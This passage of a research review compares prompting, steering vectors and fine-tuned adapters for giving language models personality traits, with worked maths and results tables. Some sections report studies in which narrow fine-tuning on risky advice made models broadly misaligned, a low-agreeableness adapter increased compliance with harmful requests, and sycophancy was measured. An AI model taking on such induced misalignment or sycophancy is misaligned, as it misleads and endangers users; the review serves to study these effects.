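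A more direct test is to control what the model learns in pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small artificial worlds in which each task has two variants. The researchers varied the share of variant 2 in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained the models to use variant 1, then fine-tuned each model on variant 2 of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the ratio of variant 2's rate in other domains to its rate in the trained domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 with more exposure in pretraining, as we would expect if fine-tuning partly revives old behaviour. For an easy task, exposure made little difference.

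### Persona Cartography

The most systematic attempt to fine-tune personality traits is a July 2026 study by Baines and colleagues, *Persona Cartography*. For each of the Big Five traits, they trained one adapter to raise it and another to lower it. They did this on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as follows:

1. Write a short "constitution" in the first person, stating that the model is high (or low) in one trait and doesn't vary on the others.
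2. Have a second model, the teacher, write one answer that fits the constitution and one that doesn't.
3. Use preference training to make the fitting answer more probable relative to the other.
4. Train the model further on reflections about its own character and on conversations with itself.

A prompted teacher model writes much of the training data, so fine-tuning partly depends on prompting. The last step of training also teaches the model to describe itself as having the trait, so a personality questionnaire is close to a test on the training material.

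Baines and colleagues used such a questionnaire, but they also had a judge model, calibrated against human-validated ratings, score open-ended text. On Llama-3.1-8B, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait the most but also changed at least one other.

The Personality in weight space project repeated this test on Qwen3.5-4B, using the original constitutions but only the preference-training stage. The table shows results from its working notes, *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), which use emotional stability instead of neuroticism and intellect instead of openness. Each number is the change in a judge's score as a percentage of the room left on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, the unmodified model scored 4.12 on extraversion, so a rise of 1.84 points is 1.84 / (7 − 4.12) = 64%.

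| Adapter | Change in its own trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, raised | +64% | Agreeableness +39% |
| Extraversion, lowered | −21% | Emotional stability +27% |
| Agreeableness, raised | +60% | Intellect −27% |
| Agreeableness, lowered | −36% | Extraversion −11% |
| Conscientiousness, raised | +35% | Emotional stability +8%, intellect −8% |
| Conscientiousness, lowered | −48% | Emotional stability −33% |
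| Emotional stability, raised | +10% | Intellect −15% |
| Emotional stability, lowered | −26% | Conscientiousness −22% |
| Intellect, raised | +68% | Conscientiousness −35% |
| Intellect, lowered | −23% | Agreeableness −16% |

Eight of the ten adapters changed their own trait most. But the percentages understate some of the spillover, because the model started near the top of some scales. The adapter for intellect raised intellect by 68% and lowered conscientiousness by 35%, yet the fall was larger in points. Intellect rose only 0.97 points from 5.57, while conscientiousness fell 1.6 points from 5.59. Each result comes from only 24 answers, so the smaller differences may be noise.

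### Scaling and combining adapters

Because an adapter is a change to the weights, researchers can multiply it by a number or add it to another:

W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

A negative s reverses the change. Baines and colleagues found that traits mostly rose or fell steadily with s, that reversed adapters acted much like adapters trained in the opposite direction, and that the effects of two adapters roughly added up. When they combined five adapters on Llama, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up fairly well until the scales summed to about 2. Larger models tolerated stronger changes.

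These regularities are weaker evidence for internal variables than they may seem. For small changes to the weights, any smooth score S satisfies

S(W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂) ≈ S(W) + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the rates at which the score changes with each adapter. Steady scaling, reversal and addition all follow from this formula, whether or not the model has a variable for the trait. They would be more informative at large scales, where the approximation could fail. The replication project's *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* reports that the behavioural effects of mixtures did not add up, so additivity may depend on the model or the training recipe.

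Baines and colleagues also used the same pipeline to train a control adapter, whose constitution called for no variation on any of the five traits. They had users wrongly object to Llama's answers and counted how often the model apologised. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Without the control, much of the change in sycophancy would have seemed to come from agreeableness.

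A broad trait can also include tendencies that conflict. The adapter for low agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, even though the definition of high agreeableness included trust and compliance. The definition also included altruism, and lower altruism could explain the result.

### Data format and answer length

Surface properties of the training data can change what a model learns. Li and colleagues changed the format of harmful training examples but kept their content. For example, they turned a question about donating blood and its bad medical answer into a programming task with the same advice in the code. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format. The questions used to measure misalignment resembled requests for advice, so the rate may be lower partly because the code examples were less similar to the test questions.

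A July 2026 study by Rao, Gong and colleagues, *An Emergent Mirage*, shows how such a property can produce a false conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one that GPT-4o wrote. Training alternated between the two kinds of answer, in the order risky, safe, risky or the order safe, risky, safe. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

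At first, training on the risky answers made the model much more misaligned, and training on about 40 safe examples reversed this. In the runs with the smallest adapter, the model then stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky answers again. A little safe data seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky answers could misalign the model again after it had recovered. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

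Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is real but less robust than earlier work suggested, and that experiments must control for features such as answer length. Risky data still caused misalignment after their correction, so the correction mainly undermines the evidence for a quick and lasting cure. They don't establish why length mattered. Longer answers give the model more text to learn from per example, and may also teach a more careful style.

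Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment in the adapter's weights. Earlier work had found a sharp turn in the weights' path during training, around when misalignment appeared. To detect turns, they subtracted the weights at each step from those five steps earlier and those five steps later, then calculated the cosine between the two differences. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. They found a turn near step 200 in the first phase, but misalignment did not rise then. Later phases had many turns, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

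### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts and some on harmful advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

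These differences revealed the training topic. When the researchers added one to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. They also gave the differences to an AI agent and asked it to infer the purpose of each model's training. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them, even though the second agent had ten times as many exchanges.

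Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted, encoding the topic all the time because every training example shared it. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data but two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The result on ordinary text was inconclusive for the third, a version of Gemma, because replacing almost any direction did some damage.

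Adding unrelated text to the training data reduced the traces, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as the original data. When the two amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. However, the added text made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

These traces complicate comparisons between methods. If every example of flattery concerns car maintenance, the average change in activations will point partly towards cars. That change could then differ from the one a sycophancy prompt causes, even if fine-tuning and the prompt raise the same variable. Two adapters trained on the same topic could also look alike even if they produce different traits.

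### Training recipe and random seed

The length of training also affects a model's traits. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell. They tried several schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, but none gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. Two adapters with different trait scores may therefore differ only in how thoroughly their models learned the data.

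According to the replication project's draft, a second training stage, on self-reflection and self-conversation, added the same direction to every adapter, whatever its trait. This direction made the model speak in character instead of giving advice to the user. It accounted for 15% of each adapter's squared length, so two otherwise unrelated adapters would have a cosine similarity of 0.15.

The random seed has a large effect on the weights themselves. LoRA writes a weight change as ΔW = BA and starts from a random A. In the project's first stage, A moved by only 1.5% of its length, as *Weight-space geometry* reports, so the seed largely determined which inputs the adapter could respond to. In a simplified calculation, if two adapters follow the same gradient from different random starts, their weight changes have a cosine of about

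rank / number of input dimensions

With a rank of 64 and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.016, so two adapters could produce the same trait in the same way and still look unrelated.

However, the pattern of relationships between traits barely changed with the seed. Cosines between adapters from different seeds correlated at 0.9966 with cosines between adapters from the same seed. According to *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*, the project used one seed for all 134 main adapters, so they can be compared with one another but not directly with adapters from another seed.

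### Training a vector into the weights

Researchers can also combine activation addition with fine-tuning by training a steering vector v into the weights. In the simplest version, they add the scaled vector αv to a layer's constant term. That layer then adds αv at every position, as it did under steering, so the model behaves exactly the same. The changed weights are therefore not new evidence for an internal variable.

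*Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* (2025) proposes training a model to behave as if someone were steering it. Another approach is to train the activations directly, for example by minimising

loss = 1 − cos(h, v)

where h is the activation at a chosen layer. The model can then learn to produce the vector's direction more strongly on some inputs than on others, which a fixed addition cannot do.

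On Llama-2-13B-chat, training with an honesty vector changed answers to morally ambiguous questions more than adding the vector did. But versions trained towards dishonesty tended to call every factual claim false or to answer almost at random, instead of reliably calling true claims false and false claims true. Adding the same vector caused a similar problem, so training had carried over a flaw in the vector. Success with both methods should therefore not count as two independent results.

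This intermediate case is more useful for finding the source of a side effect. If a model becomes less accurate when trained on flattering text but not when trained to match a sycophancy vector, changing the weights probably didn't cause the drop alone, and the training text is a more likely explanation.

### Controls for a fine-tuning experiment

The most important control is a benign fine-tune, which uses the same recipe, questions and answer lengths but leaves out the trait. One paper compared persona directions in the weights only with random directions, and a reviewer quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked for a similar control trained on general instruction data. Comparing with random directions shows whether the adapter has any structure, but not how much of that structure comes from training in general, which a benign fine-tune can measure.

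Even benign training data may change a model. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from Stack Overflow and found broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers, though the lowest-voted ones caused more. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise attributes misalignment to aligned training data. Researchers therefore need to score the original model as well as the trait and control versions.

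Researchers should also repeat the training with several seeds and report the spread of results. The context-confusion study averaged three runs and tried thresholds from 50 to 90 for the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. The misalignment rates changed with the threshold, but the trends from before to after training did not.

Researchers can check whether the effect depends on one format by teaching the trait to separate models through advice, code and ordinary conversation, then testing each model on the formats it wasn't trained on. They should also match the training loss across models where they can.

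Finally, a model that has lost a fact can't correct a user who gets it wrong, even if the model isn't sycophantic. Factual questions that don't include a user's false belief, like those Ibrahim and colleagues used, can separate this ignorance from sycophancy.

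## How the three methods depend on one another

*Persona Vectors* computes its vectors from answers a model gave when prompted with instructions, and many fine-tuning studies train on the same kind of answers. Because prompting is often a step in the other two methods, the three methods' errors are less likely to be independent.

### One description behind every step

Many comparisons of the methods start from a single written description. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) works like this:

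1. The researchers list short descriptions of concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".
2. A language model turns each description into training and test data.
3. For prompting, an instruction tells the tested model to bring the concept into its answers.
4. For activation addition, the researchers compute a vector from the activations on the training answers.
5. For fine-tuning, they train the model on those answers.
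6. A judge model scores new answers, partly on how well they express the same concept.

Studies of traits often follow the same pattern. Suppose a researcher describes sycophancy as "flattering users and agreeing warmly with whatever they say". This mixes deference with warmth, and the mixture enters the study at four points:

| Ingredient | What the researcher makes from the description | How warmth gets in |
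|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to flatter and agree warmly | The model writes more warmly |
| Steering vector | Contrasting answers, written under that instruction and its opposite | The vector points partly towards warmth |
| Fine-tuning data | Example answers that fit the description | Training teaches warmth |
| Judge's rubric | A definition of what counts as sycophantic | Warm wording earns points |

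Suppose the judge gives up to 50 points for agreeing with a user's mistakes and up to 50 for warm wording. The unmodified model gets 10 for each, or 20 in total. If all three methods raise the warmth score to 40 and leave the agreement score at 10, the total rises to 50 each time, although the model corrects mistakes as often as before. In the earlier worked example, allowing for this kind of shared artefact lowered the probability of an internal variable from 0.59 to 0.47.

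Some vectors are averages of the changes that prompts cause in a model's activations. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses about 2,000 descriptions as system prompts, including "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". The model answers 40 questions under each one. The researchers then subtract the model's activations under a neutral prompt and average the differences. If a description evokes a stereotype, the resulting vector will contain it too.

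Sharing a judge also makes the methods' results depend on one another. Wu and Henriksson tested how much a judge's own disposition affects its scores by steering three models while they graded 4,500 simulated student answers. Steering gpt-oss-20b away from "evil" raised its average grade by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering it away from hallucination lowered the average by 0.101. In the two Qwen models, no shift exceeded 0.03.

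These shifts were similar for all types of student. A uniform bias like this does little harm in a steering experiment, because it cancels when researchers subtract the baseline score from the steered score. A judge's preference for a style doesn't cancel, because steering may change the style.

### Steering trained to imitate prompts

Dependence is greatest when researchers train one method to copy another. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained activation steering to imitate what an instruction does inside the model. They had each model answer questions under a trait instruction, then ran the same answers through it without the instruction. The effect of the instruction at each token is

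Δ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

For sycophancy, Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It tended to be largest at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. Ordinary activation addition applies the same push everywhere, so Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength vary:

h → h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + c)

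Here z is the steering direction. Training sets z, w and c to minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and those the instruction produces. One version steers at a single layer, and another at every layer.

Tests of the method covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make up facts). The table shows average trait scores out of 100, with each steering method set to the same coherence as prompting.

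| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-of-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Imitation with varying strength at every layer beat the instruction on all three models, though only by about a point on the Llama models. It could beat the instruction because Heyman and Vandeputte discarded the training answers in which the instruction had failed. Imitation with constant strength at every layer did almost as well.

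To see how closely the copy matched the instruction inside the model, they calculated

relative error = |Δ_instruction − Δ_steering| / |Δ_instruction|

If the instruction changes the activation by (3, 4) and steering changes it by (3, 3), the relative error is 1/5 = 0.2. Without steering it is 1. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the varying-strength version of steering, applied at every layer, matched the instruction's activations with less error from layer 10 onwards than a different instruction for the same trait did.

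Training made this kind of steering reproduce the prompt's effect, so when both raise sycophancy, the steering result adds almost no evidence beyond the prompt result. The same judge model also selected the training answers, provided the scores that set α during training, and scored the results. If it scored warm answers as sycophantic, that error would have favoured warm answers at all three stages.

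In the experiment, one direction per layer was enough to reproduce the effect of a trait instruction, but this isn't true of every instruction. Gemma-2-9B followed instructions about the format of an answer 85.7% of the time when prompted and at most 71.9% of the time when steered. Part of the gap came from instructions that include details the method doesn't model, such as the number of sections. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions, not full system prompts. Trait instructions may therefore have unusually simple effects on the activations, but those effects could still be mostly warmth.

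### Adding a vector as a change of bias

The methods are also related mathematically. Training a steering vector v into a layer's constant term, or bias, works because of a simple identity. If the layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and its bias is b, then

(Wh + b) + v = Wh + (b + v)

For example, if Wh is (2, 3), b is (0, 1) and v is (3, −1), the result is (5, 3) either way.

Adding the vector v to a model's activations is equivalent to changing a bias only if the researcher adds v at every token, not just at the tokens of the answer. Llama and Gemma models have no bias in the relevant layers, so a researcher would first have to add one. Under these conditions, the researcher can describe the same intervention as a change to the activations or as a change to the weights.

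### Rewriting a context as a weight change

A similar step connects prompts to weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a feed-forward block, whose input depends on the context because the block comes after attention. Let a be the input at one token without the context, a + δ the input with it, and W the first matrix in the block. We want a weight change ΔW that has the same effect as the context:

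(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

ΔW a = Wδ

One solution is

ΔW = W δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length, which must not be zero. To check it, multiply by a:

ΔW a = W δ (aᵀa) / ‖a‖² = Wδ

because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The matrix ΔW is a column, Wδ, times a row, so all its rows are multiples of one another and its rank is one. Dherin and colleagues proved that it is the smallest weight change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

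Suppose W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), a is (2, 0) and δ is (1, 1). Then Wδ is (1, 2) and ‖a‖² is 4, so ΔW has rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 0). The changed matrix W + ΔW maps a to (3, 2), and W maps a + δ = (3, 1) to the same vector.

This works for one input at a time. At another token, let a be (0, 2) and let the context again add (1, 1), giving (1, 3). The original matrix would turn (1, 3) into (1, 6), but the changed matrix turns (0, 2) into (0, 4), as if there were no context. The weight change has to be recalculated for every token, whereas an adapter is the same for all tokens.

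The context's effect also bypasses the block through the residual stream. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues also add a vector to the block's output, which they note resembles a steering vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to all token positions, later blocks and layers that rescale their inputs. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend it to current designs such as Gemma and Llama. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3 1B and recalculated the weight changes at every token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model generated the same tokens as the original did with the prompt.

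Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one fixed change that works for many inputs. If an instruction changes a layer's input by δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ on n examples, the best single vector d minimises

Σ |d − δᵢ|²

The derivative, 2 Σ (d − δᵢ), is zero when d is the average of the δᵢ. This average is a difference-of-means vector computed from the same texts with and without an instruction. The derivation fits vectors from the *Persona Vectors* recipe less well, because the two sets of texts in that recipe have different answers as well as different instructions.

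Mazzawi and colleagues also fit a single weight matrix by least squares. They applied the vector and the matrix together to Gemma 3 1B in place of various instructions:

| Task | With the instruction | With the fixed change instead |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a list of numbers | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Translating French words | 97.4% correct | 92.7% correct |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% correct | 47.6% correct |
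| Rewriting toxic sentences | 6.7% still toxic | 6.2% still toxic |

The approximation works well for some instructions and poorly for others. Akar converts prompt suffixes into vectors, which is a practical example of the same link between prompts and steering.

### One formula for steering, adapters and fine-tuning

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the methods that don't use a prompt as special cases of one formula:

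output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the two changes, ΔW and Δb. Fine-tuning a layer can change both W and b. A LoRA adapter changes only W, with ΔW = BA, and activation addition changes only b, with Δb = v. Prompting is not part of this framework, though Dherin and colleagues' result could be used to include it, but only if ΔW differs at each token.

Xu and colleagues applied each kind of change to one layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and varied its strength, m. Their tests covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. For each question they took one answer that shows the target and one that doesn't, and measured

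preference = log P(answer with the target) − log P(answer without it)

With all three methods, preference changed roughly in proportion to m at first, then levelled off. The total probability of the two answers, used as a measure of whether the model still writes sensible text, peaked near m = 0. A single family of curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

The similar curves are weak evidence that the methods act on the same variable. Smoothness alone would explain the straight part of the curves, as it would the steady scaling of adapters. The formula for preference has nine adjustable constants, so it can fit many shapes. The methods also used the same test questions and acted at the same layer.

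How researchers derived a change to the model mattered more than whether the change was a vector or an adapter. On the psychopathy test, the unmodified Gemma model scored 50%. A difference-of-means vector raised the score to 53%, but a vector trained on examples raised it to 97% and an adapter trained the same way raised it to 100%.

Converting between fine-tuning and steering also has limits. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a block whose output is x + WF(x), where x is the residual stream and F(x) is what the block calculates from x. Fine-tuning W changes only WF(x), while steering after the block acts on the whole sum. If x is 2 and WF(x) is 3, doubling W gives 2 + 6 = 8, while steering that doubles the sum gives 10. The paper proves that steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions, and finds that training both together can outperform either alone.

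### Why conversion is not evidence for a trait variable

These derivations help explain how interventions on the input, the activations and the weights can lead to the same answers. But they would also hold in a model with no traits. Dherin and colleagues note that their result applies to any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. An untrained model produces gibberish, so it has no variable for sycophancy, yet we could still express a flattering prompt's effect on it as a rank-one weight change.

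Goldwaser and colleagues similarly warn that infinitely many weight changes would reproduce a context's effect, and that the existence of one doesn't show that the model works by making such a change. In Mazzawi and colleagues' work, an instruction to multiply numbers converts at least as well as an instruction about tone, so we can't learn anything specific about traits from a successful conversion.

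One intervention can also cancel another's effect on behaviour while leaving its changes to the weights almost intact. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote a steering direction into a model's weights and then trained the model further. No run reversed more than 2% of the edit, even when the model's behaviour largely returned to what it had been. The later training had countered the edit's effect through other changes.

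Adding any steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias, even if the vector comes from data unrelated to an adapter's training set, so this equivalence does not make the methods' errors dependent. The errors become related when the methods share descriptions, texts or judges. Even then, the methods can give different results. On AxBench's test of Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.731 out of 2 and fine-tuning 0.714, but a difference-of-means vector scored 0.178.

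### Reducing the dependence

The most direct remedy is for different people to write the trait definitions independently. With three definitions and three methods, researchers could build nine interventions and score them all against a fourth definition. If a prompt and a vector have similar effects only when they come from the same definition, the definition probably explains their agreement. Definitions written by a single language model would be a poor substitute because they are likely to repeat the same associations.

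Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison of emotions used different text for each method: first-person vignettes for the best few-shot prompt, human-labelled online comments for the difference-of-means vector, and sentences rewritten in an emotional tone for fine-tuning. Shared text therefore explains less of the agreement between these methods than it does on AxBench. Vectors made from the varied, human-labelled comments worked better than vectors made from the group's own cleaner, synthetic text.

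*PsychAdapter* (2024) avoids prompts. It trains small adapters on social media and blog posts, using a separate model that estimates the Big Five traits from a person's language. If the resulting model writes in a more extraverted way, it learned to do so from patterns in the posts rather than from an instruction to act extraverted. Its errors are therefore more likely to come from those patterns, such as the topics extraverts post about.

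However, making a comparison fair can make the methods less independent. *FATE-5* (2026) compares its own method with prompting, steering vectors and PsychAdapter, and trains the methods that need training on one corpus of dialogues. Sharing the corpus makes the ranking fairer, but it also makes agreement between the methods weaker evidence that they reveal the same trait.

Researchers can look for steering directions without trait prompts by using a sparse autoencoder, which learns its directions from a model's activations on ordinary text. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) changes the Big Five traits through the model's latent features, and searches over combinations of features and strengths. If such a search uses scores from the judge that does the final evaluation, the methods again depend on the same judge. A language model usually labels the features too. Steering this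 way may also be less effective, since sparse autoencoder features scored only 0.151 on AxBench's Gemma-2-2B test.

Separating the judges is easier. FATE-5 uses Llama-3.1-70B to choose its training answers and different models to evaluate the results. Researchers can also repeat the scoring with other models. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) had one DeepSeek model label users' personality traits as low, medium or high, then repeated the task with two other models. GPT-5.4 gave the same label 84% of the time and a larger DeepSeek model 82%, and neither ever chose "high" where the first model had chosen "low". Such agreement rules out errors peculiar to one judge, but not errors caused by the shared labelling instructions.

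Human raters are less likely to share a model's preferences. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' study, people ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o, although their absolute scores varied. But if the rubric doesn't separate warmth from sycophancy, human raters may confuse the two. It would be safer to ask them separately whether an answer accepts the user's mistake and how warm it sounds.

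## Whether the methods move the same internal state

Trait scores can't show whether a prompt, a vector and an adapter work in the same way inside the model. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing activation shifts. An intervention's activation shift is the model's average activation with the intervention minus its average without it, on the same questions. If a sycophancy prompt and a sycophancy adapter raise the same internal variable, their shifts should point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure that similarity with a cosine, but two shifts can have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to the trait.

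### How a shared shift inflates the cosine

Suppose that s, t₁ and t₂ are vectors of length one at right angles to one another. A sycophancy prompt shifts the activations by 3s + t₁, and an extraversion adapter shifts them by 3s + t₂. Here s is a change that almost any such intervention makes, for example from giving neutral advice to speaking as a character, while t₁ and t₂ are specific to each trait. The dot product of the two shifts is 3 × 3 = 9, and each has a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10, so

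cos = 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

The trait-specific parts have a cosine of 0, so the overall cosine of 0.9 comes entirely from the shared part, s. More generally, if the shared part is k times as long as the trait-specific part, two unrelated traits have a cosine of k² / (k² + 1), which is 0.8 when k is 2.

To remove s, researchers can measure the shifts for many traits and subtract the average shift from each one, which is called trait-centring. The set of traits needs to be large because the average still contains a little of each trait's specific part. If the specific parts of n traits are equal in length and at right angles to each other, two centred shifts have a cosine of −1/(n − 1) instead of 0. With only two traits the cosine is −1, so any two shifts look like exact opposites, but with 134 traits it is −0.008. The set also needs to be varied, because centring removes whatever the traits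 have in common, such as friendliness if they are all friendly traits.

Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of research on several open-weight models, describes a direction in the activations that tracks how far a model behaves like its usual helpful Assistant. Playing almost any character could move a model away from the Assistant, so the shared part, s, may plausibly be this movement. Methods that all caused it would be changing the same internal state, but that state would not be specific to sycophancy.

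### Personality vectors in the weights

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, found cosines above 0.90 between the activations of prompted and fine-tuned models, and inferred that the two methods bring out closely aligned traits. Most of their experiments concerned the weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ten sets of 10,000 dialogues, one for the high and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. A personality vector φ is the resulting change in all the weights. The researchers scaled it and added it to the original weights, as Baines and colleagues later did with adapters:

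θ_new = θ_original + αφ

Each model answered the BFI-44 in its own words, and a GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5. On Llama, the trait score correlated above 0.9 with the vector's scale, α, for values between 0.1 and 2, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. When the researchers added five vectors at once, the average correlation fell to 0.58. Randomly dropping half of each vector's entries and enlarging the rest raised it to 0.65. The vectors also worked in a Korean version of Llama, where the one for high extraversion raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44. They must therefore contain more than a preference for certain English phrases.

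Other results in the paper suggest that the vectors have a large shared part. Every pair of the ten vectors had a cosine above 0.3, including pairs for opposite ends of the same trait. If the vectors for high and low extraversion are ks + t and ks − t, where s (shared) and t (trait-specific) are perpendicular unit vectors, their cosine is (k² − 1) / (k² + 1). This exceeds 0.3 only if the shared part is more than about 1.4 times as long as the trait-specific part.

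The subtraction results point to the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait score, but their table shows that the score fell for all five traits. Openness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 2.28 when they subtracted the high-openness vector and to 3.44 when they subtracted the low-openness one. If the effects add, removing the part the two vectors share lowered the score by 1.38, and removing the trait-specific part lowered or raised it by 0.58, depending on the vector. By the same calculation, the shared part had the larger effect for every trait. Some answers after subtraction included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, as we would expect if the shared part were a move away from the usual Assistant.

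### Whole states and shifts

To compare prompting with fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues gave the same questionnaire items to the original model with a personality instruction and to the fine-tuned model without one. At each layer, they calculated the cosine between the two models' whole hidden states, rather than between the shifts that prompting and fine-tuning produced. Much of a hidden state depends on the input text, which was largely the same in both cases.

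Suppose the original state is (10, 0, 0), the prompt adds (0, 2, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 2). The two shifts are at right angles, yet the cosine between the resulting states, (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), is 100/104 = 0.96. Two methods can therefore produce states with a cosine above 0.90 even when their shifts are unrelated.

A useful baseline is the cosine between the fine-tuned model's state and the original model's state without a prompt. In the example, this is 0.98, slightly higher than the cosine with the prompt, so the prompt moved the state slightly further from the fine-tuned one. If the prompt had instead added (0, 0, 2), the cosine between the prompted and fine-tuned states would have been 1, above the baseline of 0.98. Either cosine can be high on its own, so the evidence is the difference between them.

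Sun and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the unprompted original. They report that the cosine declined steadily with depth, with larger drops after about layer 16, but they don't give figures in the text. If it fell well below 0.90 in the later layers, the prompt brought the original model closer to the fine-tuned one there. This would be evidence that prompting and fine-tuning change something in common, though possibly only the shared part. If it stayed above 0.90, the prompt may not have brought the original any closer to the fine-tuned model. Comparing an introversion prompt with the extraversion model would help show whether any match depends on the trait.

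The same problem affects their control test on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They found no significant difference between the original and fine-tuned models' states, and concluded that the vectors do not disturb general reasoning. But a shift at right angles to the state and one-tenth its length lowers the cosine only to 0.995. Minder and colleagues instead subtracted the activations of original and fine-tuned models, and found clear traces of fine-tuning even when the models processed unrelated text.

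Sun and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the Big Five and that the vectors only bring these representations out. Their high cosines fit this view, but whole-state cosines would probably be high even if the model had no such representations.

### The same description as a prompt and as training data

The independent Personality in weight space project made a more detailed comparison, using shifts. Its results are in working notes and on a companion website. Claude, Anthropic's language model, compiled the persona-curvature wiki (2026) from the project's code, output files and chat transcripts for a person to use in writing a blog post. The *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* still has gaps marked as pending, and no finished version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The wiki does list the claims the project has reversed, with dates.

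The project began with a description of 120 to 200 words for each of 134 traits. It used each description as a system prompt for the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B and as the basis for preference data to train an adapter. The persona-curvature wiki's *Activation-space analyses* page describes the measurements, which date from 5 September 2026. The researchers asked the model the same 64 questions with each prompt, with each adapter, and with neither as a baseline. They averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens, then subtracted the baseline average. They had chosen layer 16 in advance as the main layer to report.

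According to the persona-curvature wiki's *What the adapters do to activations*, the adapters shifted the activations about as far as the prompts did, with a median ratio of 1.01. The shifts from a prompt and an adapter for the same trait had an average cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.34 for different traits, so more than half of the same-trait cosine remains when the traits don't match.

For 43 of the 134 traits, the matching pair had the highest cosine similarity of the 134 possible pairings, and its average rank was 5. By chance, it would rank first for about one trait and have an average rank of 67.5. Ranking first is difficult because the list contains near-synonyms such as anxious, nervous and fretful.

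The adapter also produced 62% of the prompt's shift along the prompt's direction. This figure adds little to the others, since the fraction for each trait equals the cosine times the ratio of lengths, and 0.60 × 1.01 is about 0.61. The fraction was 70% after the researchers removed the shared parts, which is more informative, though they calculated this for only 16 traits. The agreement between prompts and adapters is therefore partly specific to the trait.

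Measurement noise doesn't explain why the same-trait cosine is only 0.60. When the researchers calculated each adapter's shift separately on two halves of the questions, the two shifts had a median cosine of 0.96. If a prompt and an adapter had the same effect on the activations, the cosine between their shifts should be about that high.

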